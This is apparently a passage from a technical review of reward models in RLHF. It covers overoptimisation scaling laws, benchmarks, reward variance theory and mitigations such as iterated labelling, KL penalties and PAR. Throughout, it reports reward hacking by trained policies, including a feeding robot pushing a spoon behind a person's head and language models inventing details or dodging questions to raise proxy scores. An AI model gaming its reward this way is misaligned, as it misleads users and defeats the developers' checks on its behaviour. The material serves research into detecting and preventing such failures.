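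It didn't help with feeding. The misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which does matter to the task. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards and moving it closer to the mouth looked much the same in the data. The reward model learned to reward moving backwards, and the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues found that held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which reward models would fail. With two of the four kinds of imperfect labeller they simulated, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect labeller, but the policies were far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that had trained on less data. They also measured how far two reward models of different sizes were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means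 equivalent. The larger model was closer on the kind of episodes used for training (0.21 compared with 0.23), but further away in the situations that trained policies reached (0.71 compared with 0.60).

These were small networks that learned from a few dozen measurements of the robot and its surroundings. The researchers chose tasks that showed the problem. Another task was to make a two-legged robot run, and its true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. The learned reward roughly matched the true one with 7,140 or more comparisons.

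### A large model in place of people

Measuring the intended reward throughout a language model's training would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to define what counts as a good response. They had this *gold* model label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

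To measure the amount of optimisation, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 at N = 1,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast overoptimisation erodes the gain. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving β doubles both the gain at this peak and the peak's distance from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

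The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to N = 60,000, which makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the results afterwards. β fell steadily as proxies grew, so a policy could gain more from a larger proxy before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for its effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

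Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. The reward model then ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and selecting for higher scores still raises the true reward, on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even when more length no longer helps.

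They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. If so, held-out tests would be more useful than Tien and colleagues' results suggest. However, the proxies and the gold model had the same architecture, and the test pairs came from the same kind of source as the training pairs. The study also treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

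### How far the data can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing formula for the amount of data. They treat the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy learns about these rewards from $M$ comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, the expected gain is at most

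$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy within a divergence of $K$ cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The second comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew which of these was best could expect a gain of only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$, because the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With 100 relevant responses, this limit is about $3\sigma$, and raising it to $6\sigma$ would take about 100 million relevant responses.

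Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can achieve this rate of growth, up to a constant factor. They conclude that $K$ should grow in line with $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it could reach with best-of-N, trying values of N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training set sizes, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. The results clearly show that returns diminish quickly, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and slightly more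 than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy.

This adds to the 2022 results more than it overturns them. The new theory explains the early growth with $\sqrt{K}$ and the limit set by the data, but not why the gold score eventually falls. In the proof, the proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels, so maximising the proxy can't lower the expected true reward. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of finished responses that approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They didn't involve policy training or human labels, so they did not retest the formula for reinforcement learning.

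### Equal accuracy, different failures

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared two equally accurate reward models, one built from Qwen and one from Llama, which are families of openly available language models. They limited the Qwen model's training data until both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then trained a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy with each reward model, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score.

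By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. This share depended more on the policy than on the reward model. It was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policy, and 61% and 66% for the Llama policy. Equally accurate reward models were therefore exploited to a similar degree, which fits the weak evidence from Gao and colleagues, but the resulting behaviour was completely different. The researchers asked each policy about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist, and also asked it ordinary factual questions.

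| Policy | Reward model used in training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it made things up. The Llama model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer, and policies trained on it avoided the question. A single accuracy figure did not show which failure would occur.

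The gold score in these runs levelled off and barely fell, which Wang and colleagues credit to their KL penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The gap between proxy and gold scores does seem to be widespread, but whether the gold score falls depends on the training setup.

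### Collecting new labels during training

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to label the policy's current outputs. In Atari games, agents exploited frozen reward models, but such exploits soon disappeared when labelling continued. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for language models by assuming that α and β stay the same when the reward model is retrained. Under this assumption, splitting the optimisation into $k$ equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. Each extra round adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

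In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied the labels. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth, and for most versions of the method the gains became small after the third. Training the reward model on data from all rounds to date worked much better than the alternatives, including using only the latest data. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was reliable, while policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

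In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly gave their robots' reward model new comparisons over 50 rounds. In each round, they added comparisons involving ten new episodes from the latest policy, then trained both the reward model and the policy further. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the robots still behaved poorly. New comparisons may not be enough to improve behaviour if the reward model can keep fitting them with the wrong features.

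Wang and colleagues tried spot checks instead. For a random share of responses, the policy received the gold score in place of the proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy score was much higher. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. Outside a simulation, people would have to supply the gold scores, so spot checks require some of the labelling that a reward model was meant to save.

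### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among outputs that the reward model can score reliably. But it measures only how far the policy has moved, so a harmful change can incur as small a penalty as a useful one. In the example with 1,000 equally likely outputs, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, whether the policy always produces the best output or always produces the worst.

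In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful if training would otherwise continue past the peak gold score. Wang and colleagues found that the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a very weak penalty, but at most 0.007 with penalties ten and fifty times as strong. They ran the weak-penalty test only as an exploratory check.

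Tien and colleagues trained a network to tell the reward model's training data from the policy's new behaviour, and based a penalty on it. Performance got worse, because the policy learned to exploit that network too.

### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, for example by taking the average or the minimum. Combining scores helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer. If their errors are independent, all three overrate it only 0.1% of the time, so the minimum score is rarely too high. If their errors have a common cause, all three may overrate it 10% of the time, and the ensemble is no better than one model.

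Reward models often start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons, so their errors are likely to have common causes. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that members of an ensemble make correlated errors when they share pretraining. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, combining the reward models from successive rounds helped less than training one model on all the data.

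### Limiting the reward for very high scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and change how its score enters training. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the score $r$ of the policy's response with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a response from the starting model to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

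The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response beats the reference response. By default, the method averages this probability over ten reference responses. Against a single reference, the reward is 0.5 if the two responses score the same, 0.88 if the policy's response scores 2 points higher, and 0.99995 if it scores 10 points higher. Increasing the lead from 2 points to 10 adds only 0.12 to the reward, so the policy has little to gain from extreme scores, which are the most likely to be wrong.

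In the main experiment, the researchers used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter policy on a reward model that was about 70% accurate. Another language model then compared the policy's responses with those of the supervised model it was trained from. The table gives the policy's length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the data, where 50% means no improvement over the supervised model.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
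|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to stay near its running average | 0% |
| Score from a model that averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

PAR never changes how the reward model ranks responses to a prompt, so the reward is equally accurate with and without it. Training results must therefore depend on something other than accuracy, such as reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread. Clipping also limits the reward at any given moment but fails, which suggests that a limit alone isn't enough.

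Part of PAR's benefit probably comes from more stable training. PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make these predictions harder to learn. When the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on the unmodified score, the proxy score first rose while the win rate declined, as in overoptimisation. Later, the proxy score collapsed too, which suggests that the optimisation had broken down. PAR prevented both problems. It helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic.

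The comparison after a full pass also overstates PAR's advantage, since a developer could have stopped the other runs earlier. Fu and colleagues report that PAR does little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so when to stop matters less. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on the unmodified score did not lead to collapse, and PAR made little difference.

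## Whether more accurate reward models train better policies

Developers choose reward models by accuracy because they expect a more accurate one to train a better policy. Researchers can test this by training many policies, each with a different reward model, and comparing the policies' performance with the reward models' accuracy. In such tests, accuracy has predicted fairly well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several finished answers. It has predicted less well the results of reinforcement learning, which depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

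### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first toolkit for comparing reward models on a shared test set. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and covers chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Older benchmarks mostly reused prompts from public tests, so a reward model could score well partly because its training data contained similar material.

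In five of the new benchmark's six parts, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and has to give the one acceptable response the highest score, so random scores would be right 25% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall score in the paper.

| Part | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | Best model's score |
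|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A response without made-up facts or other basic errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A response that obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The right decision to help or refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | A response that stays on the topic | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally good answers | 81.2 |

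This model's overall score, the unweighted average of the six parts, is 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge, came fifth with 79.5, but it had the highest mathematics score of the leading models, 89.8.

The part on ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the gaps among the correct ones. If it scored "red" far above "green", a policy trained on it would learn to prefer "red" even though both answers are correct.

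### Picking answers and training policies

Malik and colleagues first tested whether these benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, a method called best-of-N. An 8-billion-parameter language model from the Tulu 3 family wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers measured the quality of the responses it scored highest. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Choosing from 16 responses is fairly mild optimisation, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 1.8.

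The researchers also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 across nine skill tests, and a version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low accuracy on the benchmark tended to train worse policies. But among the reward models that matched the policy in the ways described below, all those with benchmark accuracy between 49.8 and 68.5 trained policies about as good as the DPO version.

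The experiment's design may explain some of this levelling off. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best version of the policy reached at any point. This measures how good a policy can get but hides any later decline. They also used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way the policy does, so the result may not hold for others.

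Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or had trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. The starting model mattered more. Reward models made from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy even when they had top benchmark scores, although Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu descend from the same base model. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

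Good results with best-of-N don't guarantee good results with PPO either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares three reward models that performed similarly at best-of-N, as judged by a larger model that served as the true reward. During PPO, the policies trained on two of them quickly got worse as they exploited errors in those reward models' scores.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, reports a related result for reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Scores on the original RewardBench reflected their quality overall, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length was much more stable,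 and the policy did best on a test of open-ended chat.

### Experiments that vary accuracy

Public reward models differ in size, training data and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from one language model and one set of comparisons by reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers measured success by dividing the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true reward directly. If training on the proxy raised the true reward by 1.5 and training on the true reward raised it by 2, the result would be 75%.

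Accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a correlation of 0.75 with success at best-of-N and 0.64 with success at PPO. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 57% of the variation with best-of-N and 41% with PPO (the squared correlations), so reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The relationship is substantial, though Wen and colleagues call it weak. However, the setting was artificial, because reversed labels are only one source of error and the PPO runs had no KL penalty, which left the policies freer to exploit the reward model's mistakes than in ordinary training.

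Accuracy would be a much better guide if the errors were only independent, normally distributed noise. It would then determine what share of a rise in score was real, and at 90% accuracy that share would be about 90%. In the best-of-N experiments, some combinations fell well outside the predicted pattern. For some true rewards, hardly any proxy caused a decline as optimisation increased, while for others nearly all did. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that other kinds of error were present.

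They also looked for a better way to measure accuracy. The most informative test pairs contrasted middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO, presumably because a trained policy produces more high-scoring responses. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation with PPO results, which compares only the order of the models, from 0.64 to 0.67. Testing accuracy on the prompts a developer cares most about isn't always the best way to predict PPO results. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics.

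*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models of moderate accuracy trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers trained small language models to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they saved each reward model at many points during its training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The result held for all three, and the researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models caused overfitting.

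The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers graded the policies with three other reward models that were 70% to 78% accurate. These were barely more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment, so grading errors could have changed the order near the top. Accuracy also varied with how long the reward model was trained, and anything else that changed during training could have affected the policies. The experiment used one dataset and one family of language models, all small and old by current standards. However, for relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one did, which fits later work.

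### Asking people to judge the policies

The experiments so far graded policies with other models or with tests of skill. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people grade policies instead. They first built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. The prompts all come from tests where a program can check the answer.

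*Preference Proxy Evaluations* trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, each reward model selected preferred responses, and each policy was trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the trained policies without knowing which was which.

The policy trained with the best reward model scored 1216 on the site's rating scale, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. This 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

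Accuracy at predicting human votes was the best guide to these ratings among the measures Frick and colleagues tried on the voting data. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known language models correctly had almost no relation to them. On difficult prompts, the published accuracies and ratings of the nine reward models correlate at about 0.71, with clear exceptions. Two reward models predicted 59.1% and 59.3% of votes on these prompts, but their policies ended up 28 points apart. Scores on the original RewardBench were a much worse guide, and among top models they correlated negatively with the results.

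The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. This explanation is plausible, but some of the increase could be due to chance, because there were only nine reward models and many possible measures.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests whether reward models can predict which response suits a particular person. A language model wrote two responses to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the needs of the person asking and one that deliberately ignored them. Human annotators rated both kinds as accurate, relevant and helpful, but for meeting the person's needs they gave the first nearly 5 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the response that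 met the person's needs between 72% and 76% of the time, depending on the subject. In the main test, the models had no information about the person, so they had to rely on what most people would want.

Ma and colleagues' results are too weak to support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts downstream performance. Across six reward models, benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. These correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, but with only six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The accuracy figure for each model is reliable because, as the researchers point out, they measured it on hundreds of questions, but this doesn't make up for having only six models to compare. The policy was also very small,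 with 0.5 billion parameters, and another language model graded its answers.

### Why the gaps between scores matter

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues also used the reward models only to select responses, so changing the scores without changing their order would not have affected the result. PPO and similar algorithms, known as *policy gradient* methods, use the scores themselves. The further a response scores above the policy's average, the more the training update raises its probability.

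In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each output, and a higher number makes the output more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give the rate at which training changes the number for output $y$ as

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score of the policy's outputs.

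Suppose a policy produces outputs a, b and c equally often and almost never produces d. The true order from best to worst is c, b, a, d. The table shows the scores from two reward models.

| Output | Probability | Scores with every pair in order | Scores with one pair out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | about 1/3 | 0.02 | 1 |
| b | about 1/3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| a | about 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| d | almost 0 | −1 | −1 |

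With the perfectly accurate scores, the policy's average is 0.01, so c gets a push of 1/3 × 0.01, or 0.0033. With the other scores, which wrongly put a above b, the average is 0.4 and c gets a push of 1/3 × 0.6, or 0.2, which is 60 times as strong. The mistake does little harm because a and b both score below average and lose probability to c.

Even when we rescale both sets of scores to run from −1 to 1, the second push is about 30 times as strong as the first, so the difference isn't just one of scale. The first is weaker because the accurate model uses nearly all of its range to separate d from the other outputs, and the policy hardly ever produces d.

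Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe this with a quantity called *reward variance*. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. In the example, it is about 0.00007 for the accurate scores and 0.19 for the others. Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are. It also depends on the policy, because responses that the policy rarely writes contribute little to the average. A developer can estimate it without human labels by sampling responses and scoring them.

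### Three theorems about slow learning

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes policy gradient training slow, whatever the accuracy. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score. Earlier work had already shown that training signals are weak when variance is low, but they might have grown quickly once training began. The new proof rules this out by showing that the rates at which they can change are also small.

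A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a chosen amount. There is also an almost completely inaccurate one that does so quickly, provided that the policy already produces a good enough output reasonably often. The accurate model ranks outputs correctly but gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model scores one good output much higher than all the others and ranks the rest wrongly. Inaccuracy isn't helpful in itself, since at almost every level of accuracy some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly.

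According to the third theorem, the reward model that works best for one policy may not work best for another. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to output A, another gives a high score only to output B, and both outputs are good. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never produces B will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn almost nothing from the second, because nearly everything it writes gets the same score. For another policy, the reverse may be true. A leaderboard with a single ranking of reward models therefore cannot be right for every policy. This could help explain why policies did worse with mismatched reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiments, although they did not measure reward variance.

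The first theorem applies to ordinary language models, but the other two assume a model with a separate parameter for every output. All three also assume very small training steps and a gradient computed exactly over all possible outputs, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample.

### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They made five proxy reward models by varying the share of training pairs that were *on-policy*, meaning they came from the policy itself. The remaining *off-policy* pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other language models. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing most of the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale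 before comparing their variance.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, no on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
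| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. During roughly the first two passes through the training prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of reward variance and accuracy on both kinds of pairs had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were only six reward models, though, and the squeezed reward strongly influences these figures. Among the five ordinary proxies, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rise together, so we can't tell from those five alone which of the two matters. Razin and colleagues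 acknowledge that accuracy need not correlate negatively with results for other sets of reward models, but their experiment does show that a perfect ranking isn't enough for fast learning.

The proxy trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five proxies and the lowest on-policy accuracy. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, so a high score on an ordinary off-policy benchmark can be misleading. Wen and colleagues, however, found that testing accuracy on the policy's own responses didn't consistently improve predictions. The results may differ because of how the two teams made their reward models. Wen and colleagues changed only the labels, which probably affected accuracy on all kinds of responses in a similar way. Razin and colleagues changed where the responses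 came from, so a reward model could get better on one kind and worse on the other.

Another experiment used four public reward models to train several language models. The best reward model depended on the policy, as the third theorem predicts, and the most accurate one didn't always produce the best results. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward. High variance therefore helps a policy learn faster what the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

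### Where accuracy still matters

Nobody in this debate recommends inaccurate reward models. Razin and colleagues say that more accurate ones are usually harder to exploit, and in their experiments, policies trained with them also drifted less from the starting policy to reach a given level of true reward. The advantage of an inaccurate proxy can fade with longer training, because the true reward stops rising sooner and may start to fall. Developers often stop after a few passes through the data, when a proxy with high variance has the best chance of outperforming a more accurate one.

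How much accuracy helps also depends on how the developer uses the scores. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This fits the results of Malik and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues, who found that accuracy predicted performance better for best-of-N than for PPO.

Developers could try to speed up learning from an accurate reward model by multiplying its scores by a large number. In the four-output example, multiplying the accurate scores by 60 would give c the same push as the inaccurate scores do. However, real training estimates each push from a limited sample of responses, and multiplying the scores also amplifies the random error in these estimates. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling didn't change the overall pattern. They suggest that rescaling might work better with more samples per prompt, or that developers could train reward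 models to leave larger gaps between good and bad responses.

Accuracy might also be more useful if it gave less weight to harmless mistakes. Shang and colleagues study which mistakes do harm, using a simplified policy and a single prompt. They show that a wrong score below the policy's average usually does little damage, because training makes that output less likely. The exception is an output that is actually among the best. A wrong score for a very rare output also has little effect, because the size of the training update depends on the output's probability. The guarantee for rare outputs covers only a limited amount of training, and the longer the training lasts, the rarer the output has to be. It doesn't rule out the overoptimisation that happens when a policy trains long enough to find outputs it rarely produced before.

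Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 59% of the time, a mediocre one 40% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.21. Training pushes the policy towards each answer by the answer's probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.4 × 0.29, or about 0.12, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.79, or about 0.008, for the best one. Training on the true reward therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the best answer gets a push upwards.

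Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that account for how much each mistake would harm the given policy. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen language models, these measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

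## Adding human preferences to a reward that already exists

Many control tasks already have a reward of some kind, so human judgements only have to supply what it lacks. That depends on what is wrong with the reward:

- **It is correct but sparse.** In the Atari game Skiing, the player learns how many gates it passed only when the run ends. People don't have to define success here, but they can help the agent find it sooner.
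- **It leaves something out.** A robot may earn points for reaching a goal quickly and none for keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles. People have to supply the missing concern and show how much it matters.
- **It is wrong when pursued hard.** If self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic, they can raise it by blocking the on-ramp. People have to identify the behaviour that exploits the reward, and the learned part has to make it unattractive.

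### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

*Reward shaping* means adding extra reward to help an agent learn faster. The agent maximises total reward, so if the extra reward is badly designed, the agent can end up pursuing it instead of the intended goal.

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching its destination, which ends the episode, and nothing before that. To guide it, a programmer adds 1 point every time it enters a doorway five steps from the destination. At γ = 0.99, a robot standing in the doorway can go straight to the destination and collect 10 × 0.99⁴, about 9.6. If it instead steps out of the doorway and back in forever, it earns a point on every second step, for a total of 0.99/(1 − 0.99²), about 49.7. The best policy is now to keep stepping in and out of the doorway without ever reaching the destination.

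The potential shaping described earlier avoids this. Its bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the doorway has a potential Φ of 1 and everywhere else has 0, entering the doorway earns 0.99 and leaving it earns −1. Circling forever then adds up to −1, and going straight to the destination gives 8.6. Without any bonus, the two would be worth 0 and 9.6, so shaping lowers both by exactly 1.

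The same happens for any potential. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the bonuses sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each situation along the way adds its potential when the agent enters and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. The term for the final situation vanishes if Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

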